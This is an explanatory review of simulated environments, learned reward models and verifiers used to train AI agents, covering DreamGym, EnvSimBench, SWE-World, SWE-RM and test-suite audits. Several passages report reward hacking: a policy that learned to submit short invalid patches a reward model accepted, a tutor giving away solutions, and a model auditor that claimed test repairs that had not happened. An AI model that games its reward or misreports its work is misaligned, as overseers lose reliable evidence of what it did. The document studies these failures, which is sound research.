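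The problem persisted with the newer technology. On the two largest designs, each tested in three technologies, human experts beat pre-trained AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. Its placements had lower estimated congestion, but in the 7-nanometre tests the routing software completed both AlphaChip's and the experts' placements with few or no errors, so the agent had been avoiding congestion that the router could handle anyway.

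Comparing placements from different algorithms is a hard test for a proxy. The proxy may be more reliable for ranking many placements from the same algorithm, which would be enough for screening as long as accurate tools make the final choice. Google's team seems to have worked this way when it compared methods. According to *That Chip Has Sailed*, the engineer responsible for each block ranked the competing placements using only the final measures, without knowing which method had produced each placement.

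## Can a language model stand in for a software environment?

Even agents that work in software, such as those that shop online or manage a database, can need a simulator, because real software is often too slow or too easy to damage for the thousands of rollouts that reinforcement learning needs. Several teams have replaced the real software with a language model that reads the agent's action and predicts the software's reply.

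### Why real software is slow to practise on

Each rollout should start from the same state, but a website doesn't reset itself. If an agent cancels an order or deletes a product, the change is still there for the next attempt, and on a live site it may be permanent. Live sites also block visitors who send too many requests, and search engines charge for automated queries. Pages change without warning, and *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fails because a shop has renamed its "Add to Cart" button "Add to Basket".

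Private copies of websites prevent permanent damage but still need resetting. WebArena, a widely used set of such copies, includes a shop, a forum and a site where programmers share code. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to run reinforcement learning on it. The team could keep only four servers running, so at most four agents could practise at once. After the agents had attempted every task, the team restarted the servers and reset the sites by hand. Some rollouts still failed to run properly, and WebArena's checker marked some results wrongly.

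A developer can also write a program that imitates the software. This program runs quickly and keeps exact records, but someone has to write every rule. Li and colleagues contrast these code-based environments with neural ones, in which a trained network produces the reply. Code is more reliable, but a network can respond to almost any action, including ones its developers never considered.

### How DreamGym works

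DreamGym, the system that Chen and colleagues built, is a neural environment based on an ordinary language model. It makes no attempt to reproduce a web page. A real page arrives as code full of headers and tags, while a state in DreamGym is a short text that lists the products, buttons and other things the agent can use. One step works like this:

1. The agent chooses an action, such as clicking on a product.
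2. DreamGym searches a store of past steps for the ones most similar to the current state and action. The store starts with recordings from the real environment and grows as agents practise.
3. The simulator reads those examples, the task and the rollout so far, and reasons in writing about what the action would do.
4. It then writes the next state and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise.

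The simulator is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, fine-tuned on recordings of people and agents using the real environments. For every recorded step, a stronger language model wrote an explanation of why the action led to that result. The simulator learned to write the explanation and then the next state.

DreamGym also invents new tasks by writing variations on existing ones. It prefers to vary tasks that the agent solves about half the time, and Guo and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this choice. A policy-gradient algorithm learns from the difference between an attempt's reward and the average reward for that task. If the agent always succeeds or always fails, there is no difference to learn from. For a task with success rate p, they show that the average squared size of the update is roughly proportional to

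p(1 − p)

This value is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time and zero when it always succeeds. The proof assumes that successful and failed attempts would otherwise change the policy by about the same amount. A large update isn't necessarily useful, but a task that produces no update wastes training time.

Chen and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. On WebShop, a test in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description, agents trained with the complete system succeeded 63.9% of the time. The success rate fell to 59.2% without the store of past steps, 57.3% without new tasks, and 55.8% without the written reasoning.

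### What agents learned in DreamGym

The team tested the agents on WebShop, WebArena and ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household jobs such as heating an object and putting it away. The table shows success rates for agents based on Llama-3.1-8B. All except those in the first row learned with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and favours the ones that scored above the group's average.

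| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded examples | 20,000 | 35.1% | 68.0% | 5.5% |
| Practice in the real environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Practice in DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Practice in DreamGym, then in the real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

On WebShop, agents trained only in DreamGym did almost as well as agents trained on 80,000 real steps, scoring 62.5% on average compared with 64.2%. The averages cover six combinations of three language models and two training algorithms. On ALFWorld the gap was larger, at 63.9% compared with 69.5%, and synthetic practice did worse in every combination. Adding 5,000 real steps to the synthetic practice raised the averages to about 70% on WebShop and 71% on ALFWorld, both higher than with real practice alone. Even with those steps, the result was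 slightly below that of real practice in three of the twelve comparisons across the two benchmarks, by at most 1.2 points.

The WebArena results are harder to interpret. The success rates of agents trained in DreamGym are above 30% in the paper's text but between 9.1% and 14.5% in its results table. With 165 test tasks, the difference between 6.1% and 9.1% is five tasks. Synthetic practice beat real practice in all six combinations and took between a third and a fifth of the time. Some of the advantage may come from faults in the real set-up, because the team left the failed and misjudged rollouts in the training data.

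The zero in the table covers only the agent's own practice. Training the simulator took 3,600 recorded rollouts from WebShop and 5,200 from ALFWorld. At about ten steps per rollout, that is roughly 36,000 and 52,000 real steps, a large fraction of the 80,000 that the other agents needed. But many of the recordings already existed, and one simulator can train any number of agents. Some recordings came from people or expert programs, so the simulator may have passed on knowledge that an agent practising in the real environment has to discover for itself.

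The "real" environments here are themselves programs. WebShop imitates a shop, and ALFWorld is a game. The experiment shows that a language model can replace these programs for training, but it doesn't include a live website.

### What the proof guarantees

Chen and colleagues argue that practice data should be varied and informative, and should show the right consequences of an action, but need not be realistic in every detail. They support this with a lower limit on how much an update made in the simulator improves the policy in the real environment:

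real improvement ≥ G − 4γVδ/(1 − γ)² − 2[ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γRε_P/(1 − γ)²]

G is the improvement the simulator predicts. R is the largest possible reward for a step, V = R/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value, and δ limits how far the update may change the policy in any state. ε_R is the largest error in the reward, and ε_P is the largest share of probability the simulator gives to the wrong next state. The last part is the bound from the simulation lemma, doubled because the simulator's estimates may be wrong for both the old policy and the new one.

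The proof assumes that both error limits hold for every state and action, including ones the recordings never covered. It also assumes that no update exceeds δ in any state, while PPO and GRPO only discourage large changes.

This guarantee is weak even for a very accurate simulator. Suppose the reward is perfect, the simulator misplaces half a percent of the probability, and the agent looks ten steps ahead, so γ is 0.9. The last part then comes to 2 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.005/0.1² = 1.8. A successful rollout in DreamGym earns a total reward of 1, so no update could improve the policy enough to overcome a penalty of 1.8. If the proof also uses the fact that no value can exceed 1 in these tasks, the penalty falls to 0.18. An update would still have to raise the predicted success rate by more than 18 percentage points to guarantee any real improvement, and single updates are rarely that large.

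The theorem also allows less inaccuracy than the argument it supports. It compares the simulator with reality after both have been reduced to short texts, so the simulator can leave out a page's layout, but listing the wrong products counts as a full error. Grimm and colleagues' idea of value equivalence is a better reason to tolerate wrong details, since a page with the wrong colours does no harm if the agent should still click the same button.

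### Predicting 400 tool calls

DreamGym's results show whether agents learned, which is only indirect evidence that the simulator was right. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy directly, using 400 tool calls (commands that an agent sends to a program) from 167 small programs for purposes such as managing investment funds or checking passwords sent to a phone. For each call, a language model received all the program's stored data, the call and the code that would handle it, and had to predict the program's reply and every change to the stored data. The correct answers came from running the code.

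The models had an easier task than DreamGym's simulator, which has no code to read and must infer the current state from the rollout so far. They also predicted only one step at a time, so a mistake in one prediction could not affect the next.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of replies, then the percentage of states, that were exactly right. The columns group the calls by how many changes they made to the stored data.

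| Model | No change (100 calls) | 1–2 changes (50) | 3–6 changes (200) | 7–12 changes (50) | All calls | All calls, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 / 100 | 80 / 22 | 76.5 / 8.5 | 26 / 4 | 72.5 / 32.5 | 69.0 / 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83 / 100 | 84 / 46 | 65.0 / 17.0 | 42 / 24 | 69.0 / 42.3 | 72.3 / 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 / 100 | 80 / 40 | 75.0 / 17.5 | 74 / 26 | 74.5 / 42.0 | 72.3 / 42.0 |
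| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 / 100 | 96 / 48 | 68.0 / 17.5 | 68 / 18 | 74.0 / 42.0 | 84.0 / 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 / 99 | 10 / 40 | 12.5 / 12.0 | 12 / 16 | 25.5 / 37.8 | 65.3 / 39.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 / 99 | 32 / 50 | 22.0 / 16.0 | 8 / 22 | 33.0 / 41.8 | 33.5 / 41.8 |
| GLM-5 | 77 / 100 | 94 / 44 | 81.5 / 14.0 | 70 / 28 | 80.5 / 41.0 | 79.3 / 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned 4B model | 78 / 99 | 92 / 58 | 89.5 / 23.5 | 30 / 12 | 79.5 / 45.3 | not tested |

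The models almost always predicted the state correctly when a call changed nothing, but none of the seven large models was right more than 17.5% of the time when a call made three to six changes. The overall figures are less impressive than they look because a program that always answered "no change" would score 25%.

A larger set of 1,300 calls, with 100 for each number of changes, shows the same steep drop in accuracy. The models predicted 53% to 81% of the states correctly when a call made one change, 22% to 39% when it made two, and 1% to 6% when it made five. Accuracy then rose to between 6% and 24% at seven changes. In the original test, the long lists of changes that models predicted correctly were nearly always repetitive, such as marking ten consecutive dates in a calendar as unavailable, which is easier to predict than five different changes.

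Letting the models reason before answering made little difference to the accuracy of the states they produced. On calls that changed the state, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 10% to 19%, but no other model gained more than about 2.5 percentage points. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The last row of the table shows a model with only 4 billion parameters, which Liu and colleagues trained on 6,230 examples from other programs. It predicted states slightly better overall than any of the large models, so a developer may get more from a small specialised simulator than from an expensive general one. But it was also nearly always wrong after five changes. The team used this model to help produce new environments but did not train an agent in any simulator.

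### Errors that don't matter

Exact matching makes the models look worse than they are. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted only 15% of error messages correctly, mainly because it left out the structured wrapper that the program puts around messages such as "Security not found". Most agents would understand either version. With reasoning, Claude's share of correct replies to calls that changed something rose from 12% to about 61%, but its state predictions hardly improved.

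The states also contain values that no model can predict from the code, because many programs record the time of an action or create a random-looking identifier. In one example, a call to check a one-time password had to update five fields. Qwen identified all five, but its guess for the time was 34 seconds off, so the whole state counted as wrong.

Between 23% and 28% of the wrong states on calls with three or more changes involved a value of this kind, with GPT-5.4 at 28%. If those GPT-5.4 predictions had no other errors, which is unlikely, fixing these values would raise its accuracy on these calls from 19% to about 42%, and most of its wrong states would remain.

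Some of the remaining errors are simple mistakes about how the program works. Four models refused to add three valid wildlife sightings, and three of the four objected to valid latitudes, such as 38.75. DeepSeek rejected a request to complete a task because the task was "already completed", although the data it was given listed the task as "in progress". An agent trained on such refusals will learn to avoid an action that works.

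### A correct reply with a wrong state

The agent can see a false refusal, but it can't see an error when the reply is right and only the stored data are wrong. In the password example, DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 all gave the correct reply and marked the password as used, but left the "verified" field unchanged. The agent would read that the check had succeeded, while the simulated program still listed the user as unverified.

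On calls with three changes, when DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-5.4 or GLM-5 got the state wrong, its reply was still exactly right 72% to 86% of the time. A developer who checked the simulator by reading its conversations would miss most of these errors.

The effect of this error depends on how the simulator keeps track of state. If it saves the predicted state and uses it for the next step, it may refuse the unverified user a payment several steps later. The agent then gets no reward for a rollout in which it did everything right, and training makes its correct actions less likely. If the simulator's only record is the conversation, as in DreamGym, it will probably treat the user as verified, because the verification appears there. But it will have to invent anything missing from the conversation, such as an account balance, and may give a different figure each time. The simulator also decides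 the reward, so it can reward a task that the real database would show to be unfinished.

### Why DreamGym works anyway

DreamGym produced capable agents with a small model as the simulator, while much larger models failed most of the harder EnvSimBench calls. This is partly because the tasks differ. In WebShop, the agent searches, reads, chooses options and buys, and nearly everything that matters is on the page. A simulator that invents a plausible list of products still gives useful practice in refining a search or checking a description. In ALFWorld, the simulator has to keep track of more, because an object must stay where the agent put it. The loss from purely synthetic practice was about three times as large there as in WebShop. Two environments are too few to establish a pattern, but this difference is what we would expect from hidden errors. Neither environment resembles a bank's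 records, where one command may change five fields in three places.

The agents seem to have learned general habits as well as facts about one site. Those that practised in DreamGym's version of WebShop did better on WebArena than agents that had imitated recordings from WebArena itself. The benefit didn't extend from websites to household tasks, where performance dropped sharply.

Another experiment in ALFWorld shows that inaccurate predictions can help an agent even when they add little information. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) studied agents that imagine the result of each possible action before choosing one. Two thirds of the objects that one model imagined finding were not there, yet imagining raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%. Notes that only reminded it of what it had already seen produced two thirds of that gain. The experiment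 tested planning, not training, but it suggests that an agent's success is not reliable evidence of its simulator's accuracy.

The same study suggests that a simulator helps an agent when it contains knowledge the agent lacks. On single decisions, giving a model its own predictions changed its accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, while giving a small model a larger model's predictions improved its accuracy by 5 points. DreamGym's simulator also contained knowledge its agents lacked, because it had learned from thousands of real recordings they had never seen.

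For tasks with complicated records, it is safer to store the data with ordinary code and use a language model only for what code can't easily provide, such as varied tasks or natural replies. SWE-World, described in the next section, applies language-model simulation to programming tasks.

### A simulated search engine

A language model is better suited to simulating web search than database updates, because a search doesn't change the web and so leaves no hidden state for the model to get wrong. Training with real web search is also expensive, since an agent may send hundreds of thousands of queries.

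In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the search engine with a fine-tuned language model that writes the documents a search might return. A few words in the model's prompt determine whether those documents are useful or misleading. The team increased the share of misleading documents during training, so the agent gradually learned to cope with bad results. A real search engine doesn't allow control over that share. They estimate that 64,000 queries cost about $590 through a Google search service and about $70 with a 14-billion-parameter simulator.

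In tests with real search results, agents trained on a simulator with 7 billion parameters did about as well as agents trained on a real search engine, and those trained on a larger one did slightly better. The simulator's prompt contained each question's correct answer, which helped it. The test questions were also factual, and a language model can answer many of them from memory. The approach would probably work less well for yesterday's news or a company's private files, where the simulator would have to invent nearly everything. But an agent that has learned when to search and how to compare sources can get its facts from the real search engine later.

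### Simulated users

Developers already use language models to simulate customers in reinforcement learning, and the customers' behaviour is part of what the agent should learn to handle.

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were politer and more forthcoming than real ones. They combined their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, covering the agent's success rate, the customer's ratings and four aspects of behaviour. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. Four models that other teams had trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models in the main comparison. When the agent made a mistake, simulated customers tended to change their approach quietly where people would object, so an agent trained on them gets little practice at being told it is wrong.

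The simulated customers in that study made the job too easy, but simulators can also err in the other direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran the shopping part of the same customer-service test with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made the agent look better than it did with those people on moderately difficult tasks, and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English, so an agent trained on them would be least prepared for those customers.

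Simulated customers can also break their instructions in ways that don't affect the agent's reward. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one who gives a phone number before the agent has asked for it. The agent can still complete the order and earn its reward, but it misses the chance to practice asking for information. According to the same study, the most common failure of simulated users has almost no effect on the agent's reward. The study measures whether simulated users follow their instructions, not whether they resemble people.

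### Simulated students

A tutor needs practice with students who make mistakes, and language models are bad at imitating those mistakes. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,000 online conversations between human tutors and middle-school students working on maths problems. At each point in a conversation, a model had to write what the student would say next.

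When a real pupil had made an error, models told only to act like a student made the same error about 1% to 3% of the time, and models fine-tuned on real conversations did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even a model given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in the same conversation did so only 19% of the time. No simulator could predict every error, and a tutor can still practise on a realistic error that the particular pupil didn't make. But the models that were only given instructions also answered correctly too often, and those shown an example conversation wrote nearly 11 words per turn, compared with about 4 for the real pupils. A tutor trained with these models would therefore mostly practise on articulate pupils who already know the answer.

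*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Fourteen used simulated students, and ten measured whether people learned anything. The review warns that a tutor trained against one simulator can learn shortcuts that work only on that simulator. A simulated student may pretend to be confused, reveal an answer it was not supposed to know, or learn at an unrealistic speed. According to the review, each of these faults makes the tutor look better than it is. In one experiment it describes, a tutor gave away more of the solutions when it was rewarded for getting simulated students to solve problems immediately.

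The most important question about a simulated student used for training is how it responds to teaching. Matching recorded conversations can't settle this, because a tutor in training will try explanations that nobody gave the real student. Replaying old commands couldn't validate the heating simulator for the same reason. *StudentSim* (2026) therefore separately scores how well a simulator matches the later records of the student it learned from and whether it reaches the correct answer when a tutor guides it. A high score on the second measure gives a tutor something to work towards, but real students don't always understand a good explanation. Researchers would have to give the same guidance to the simulator and the real student to find out how closely their responses match.

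## How do simulators compare with learned reward models and verifiers?

A simulated shop or search engine predicts what happens after each of the agent's actions. Often a developer also needs, or only needs, to know whether the finished work is good. When an agent fixes a bug, for example, a simulator predicts what the program will print, a reward model predicts how the repair would be judged, and a verifier checks whether the repaired program gives the right results.

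| | Simulator | Reward model | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The next state or observation | A score for an answer or a rollout | Correct or incorrect, sometimes with details |
| Cost | A computation for every step | Usually one model call per rollout | Anything from comparing two numbers to running a large test suite |
| Delay | Feedback during the task | Usually feedback at the end | Feedback once there is a result to check |
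| Data needed | The system's rules, or recordings of actions and their effects | Many examples labelled good or bad | A reference answer, a set of tests or a formal specification |
| Typical error | A wrong consequence that affects later steps | A high score for bad work that looks good | Accepting mistakes the tests don't cover, or rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form |

The task determines whether a developer needs a simulator, a reward model, a verifier or some combination. A model answering a maths question needs only a verdict on its answer, because it doesn't interact with an environment before answering. A coding agent needs the output of its commands while it works and a reward at the end. The categories also overlap, because a trained model that labels a patch correct or incorrect is both a reward model and a verifier.

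### Predicting test results without running tests

A learned model is most like a simulator when it predicts the result of running code, because getting its verdict right requires working out what the code would do. *Aletheia* (2026) studies such models, which avoid setting up and running each program. It notes that existing ones are brittle, because rewriting a program without changing its behaviour can cause a wrong verdict.

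*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced both program output and the final tests with models. The system was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real bug reports from 12 Python projects. The agent receives the bug report and the project's code, and submits a patch, which is a set of edits. Hidden tests then check whether the patch is correct. Some failed before the fix and should now pass, and the others check that everything else still works. The reward is 0 if any test fails.

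Running these tests requires a container for each task, which is an isolated copy of the project with the right version of every library. Reinforcement learning needs many containers at once, and some projects can't be built in one at all. SWE-World divides the work into three parts:

1. A simple sandbox really carries out file commands such as searching and editing. They cost almost nothing, and an invented file could badly mislead the agent.
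2. For commands that run the project's code, a transition model predicts the printed output, any error messages and the exit code.
3. When the agent submits a patch, a reward model writes a simulated test report and then gives a reward of 1 or 0.

The team fine-tuned both models from general-purpose language models with 32 or 72 billion parameters. The transition model was trained on 26,000 examples and the reward model on 21,000, all from agents working in real containers. As in DreamGym, a stronger language model added written reasoning to the examples, and the reward model learned to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

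SWE-World therefore needs real execution to get started, and then servers to run two large models. In return, training can include projects that don't build. The team collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 projects. The largest of the three container-based collections in their comparison has 6,500 tasks from 1,429 projects.

### What SWE-World's agents achieved

To test the transition model, the team gave the same agent, MiniMax-M2.1, program output from different sources. Real tests judged the final patches.

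| Source of program output | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Real execution | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned model, 72 billion parameters | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, without fine-tuning | 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, without fine-tuning | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuned model, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% |

With the best simulated output, the agent solved 41 fewer tasks than with real output. The fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter model beat GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model, by only four tasks.

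Training on simulated rollouts caused no such loss. The team had strong agents produce 5,700 rollouts with SWE-World and 5,700 in real containers, then trained separate copies of a 32-billion-parameter coding model to imitate each set. The model trained on simulated rollouts solved 52.2% of tasks and the one trained on real rollouts solved 51.4%, a practically equal result that differs by four tasks. A model trained on a mixture of 9,300 simulated and real rollouts solved 53.8%.

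The team's data filtering probably explains why the simulator's errors did so little harm. They kept only rollouts that the reward model accepted, and the policy learned to imitate the agent's reasoning and actions, not the simulated output. If a false error message misleads the agent, the rollout usually fails and is filtered out. The team then has to generate more rollouts, but the policy doesn't necessarily learn anything wrong from the simulator's mistakes.

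Reinforcement learning with both models raised the success rate from 52.0% to 55.0% for the 32-billion-parameter policy and from 25.6% to 30.0% for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

The larger reward model matched the real test results on 77.0% of patches. It accepted about 81% of the patches that passed the tests, and 78% of the patches it accepted had passed. These figures imply that it accepted about 27% of the patches that failed. The smaller reward model, which the team used for reinforcement learning, matched the test results on 75.4% of patches and had a similar false-positive rate.

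### Why a wrong verdict does more damage

Sun and colleagues conclude that agents can tolerate small errors in simulated output but that training can't tolerate a poor final verdict. If a simulated error message has the wrong line number, the agent can open the file, run another command and correct itself, but the verdict comes last, so no later step can correct it.

The reward also depends on every predicted test result, which leaves little room for mistakes. The tasks the team collected have about 44 relevant tests each. If a model predicted each result with 99% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all 44 right only 64% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so this figure is a rough illustration.

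The team's main evidence comes from training the models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% when each version had 4,000 training examples. Adding it to the transition model raised the agent's success rate only from 55.2% to 56.0%.

The team also ran reinforcement learning with a reward model that did not write out its reasoning. After about 20 training steps, the rollouts suddenly became much shorter because the policy had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model accepted. When the reward model did write out its reasoning, the reward rose steadily and the rollouts shortened only gradually.

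This is good evidence that a weak verdict can ruin training, but the evidence that agents recover from wrong output is less direct. Reasoning may have helped the transition model so little because it didn't make the simulated output more accurate, just as it didn't improve most models' state predictions in EnvSimBench. The loss of 41 tasks also shows that agents don't recover from every error. A training run with a deliberately worse transition model would be a better test.

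Another reason to expect the difference is that SWE-World's reward model judges the final patch without receiving the simulated output from earlier steps. A false message from the simulator can waste the agent's time, but it can't earn a reward unless it leads to a patch that the reward model accepts. When the reward model wrongly accepts a patch, the agent gets the reward directly, so training reinforces whatever triggered the error.

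### Selection with the answer in hand

SWE-World reports that test-time selection, where an agent produces several answers and a verifier chooses one, raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. The agent wrote eight patches for each task, the reward model judged each patch three times, and the patch with the highest average score became the final answer. Two verifiers from other projects reached 59.4% and 59.6% with eight candidates.

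SWE-World's reward model receives the reference patch, which is the fix the project's developers wrote, along with the hidden tests and a summary of the bug based on the patch and tests. Under its instructions, a patch equivalent to the reference should give the same results. Checking a patch against a known solution is much easier than judging it without one.

This is legitimate during training, when the developer has a reference patch for every task and the agent never sees it, but not at test time. Nobody has a reference patch for a new bug, and a developer who already had the hidden tests could just run them. The selection procedure uses the same inputs as training, and Sun and colleagues report no result without them. The 68.2% result therefore probably depends heavily on the reference and doesn't show how well the method would work on an unsolved bug.

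The 60.2% result has a similar weakness. The transition model also receives the reference patch, so its simulated output may give the agent hints about the correct fix that real output would not.

### Two reward models that select equally well

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model that needs neither the reference patch nor the tests. It reads the record of a rollout and the final patch, and answers only yes or no to whether the agent fixed the bug. The score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two:

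score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Early in the project, the team compared two versions, A and B, each trained on 20,000 rollouts. In test-time selection, A raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points and B by 4.5. When the team used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved steadily, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Selection depends only on which candidate gets the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses all the scores. As an invented example, suppose two reward models, X and Y, score four attempts at the same task:

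| Attempt | Result | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Both models select attempt 1, so comparing their selections doesn't show which model is better. But an algorithm such as GRPO compares each score with the group's average, which is 0.5 for X and 0.625 for Y. With Y's scores, training discourages the correct attempt 2 and reinforces the wrong attempt 3.

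AUC (area under the curve) measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. The example has four pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt. X scores the correct attempt higher in all four, so its AUC is 1. Y does so in only two, so its AUC is 0.5.

Calibration measures whether the scores can be read as probabilities. Of all the rollouts with a score of 0.7, about 70% should be correct. To measure this, Shum and colleagues sort the rollouts into ten groups by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

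ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of rollouts) × |success rate − average score|

Suppose half of the rollouts score 0.9 but only 60% of them are correct, and the other half score 0.2 and 20% are correct. The error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. A lower error is better.

Version A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. Either difference could explain the collapse, but the comparison can't separate them. The training data also differed. A was trained on rollouts by several policies on several collections of tasks, with two correct rollouts for every wrong one. B was trained on a single collection, with four wrong rollouts for every correct one.

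Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for calibration, but it doesn't hold in general. They claim that a perfectly calibrated score produces the same average update to the policy as the true result would. But if 40% of all rollouts are correct, a model that scores every rollout 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, and the policy learns nothing from it. The training algorithm also subtracts the group's average, so a reward model that scores everything 0.2 too high would do no harm if the score were the whole reward.

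Ranking is therefore probably more important than calibration, but the paper's AUC is an imperfect measure of it too. The team calculated AUC over all 16,000 test rollouts together, so most pairs compare attempts at different tasks, and a model could score well by recognising which tasks are easy. Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task, so an AUC calculated separately for each task would be more relevant to training.

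### Learned, real and combined rewards

The final version of SWE-RM learned from about 100,000 rollouts labelled by real tests. A version trained on only 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of the version trained on 100,000. The amount of text the model could read at once also mattered, because only 12.5% of the rollouts fit within 32,000 tokens, while 99.5% fit within 128,000.

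Using SWE-RM to select from 32 candidates at test time raised one agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger agent's from 67.0% to 74.6%. With the better of two verifiers that ran tests written by language models, the rates were 54.6% and 67.6%. Unlike SWE-World's result, these gains didn't depend on a reference patch.

For reinforcement learning, the team compared four rewards: the real tests, SWE-RM's score, a combination of both, and the score of a weaker reward model. The combined reward was:

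- 1 + score, if the patch passed the tests
- −0.5 + score, if the agent didn't finish
- 0 + score, otherwise

Because the score lies between 0 and 1, it can never rank a failed patch above one that passed. It only ranks failed patches against each other and passing patches against each other, which is useful when all 16 attempts at a task fail and the tests alone can't distinguish them.

On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for the one trained with real tests alone. Training with SWE-RM's score alone produced faster progress at first but weaker results later. The table shows success rates on four other benchmarks.

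| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Real tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Weaker reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the real tests, and combining the two did 1.5 to 2.5 points better than the tests alone on every benchmark. Each of these gains is small enough to be luck, but all of them being luck is less likely. The weaker reward model did far worse, although it was about as good as SWE-RM at test-time selection. The team calls it poorly calibrated, but it also had a lower AUC and had learned from only 5,000 rollouts.

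### When the tests are wrong

These experiments use the real test results as ground truth. Running code shows exactly what it does on the tested inputs, but the tests can be incomplete or require behavior that nobody asked for.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that pass the tests. In one task, a patch to the web framework Django must give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests only used passwords that were already text, so twenty-five patches from different agents passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

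To find such gaps, the team first had a language model write tests for relevant lines of code that no existing test reached. The team then created plausible but wrong patches that passed all the existing tests, and new tests to reject them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

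New tests can be faulty too. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand, found that their own tests were too strict on 53, and corrected those tests. With those 53 tasks excluded, the stronger tests still rejected 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), also found wrong patches that passed all the developers' tests. It traced 36.4% of the clearly wrong ones to faulty changes that the developers' fix did not include.

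Tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests imports a function, `get_annotation`, that the bug report never mentions, so a correct patch that uses a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

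OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had memorised parts of it, including some of the reference patches, and no longer reports scores on it.

These faults make the results for learned models harder to interpret. When SWE-World's reward model disagrees with the tests, the error may be in the tests. The stronger tests give a rough estimate of how often the original tests accept wrong solutions. If the stronger tests are right, the top agent got 37.8% of its tasks wrong, and the original tests accepted wrong solutions on 16.6% of all tasks, a false-positive rate of about 44%. Models that learn from test results can also learn the tests' mistakes. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no agent had solved, partly because overly strict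 tests may have rejected correct solutions.

Asking a language model whether a test suite is good enough is unreliable. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a language model that judged whether new tests would block known wrong patches. Running the tests showed that 30 of its 61 checkable approvals were wrong. Of the seven faulty tasks the model reported as repaired, only one had been. The dependable check is to run each new test on both the correct patch and the wrong one, and confirm that only the correct one passes.

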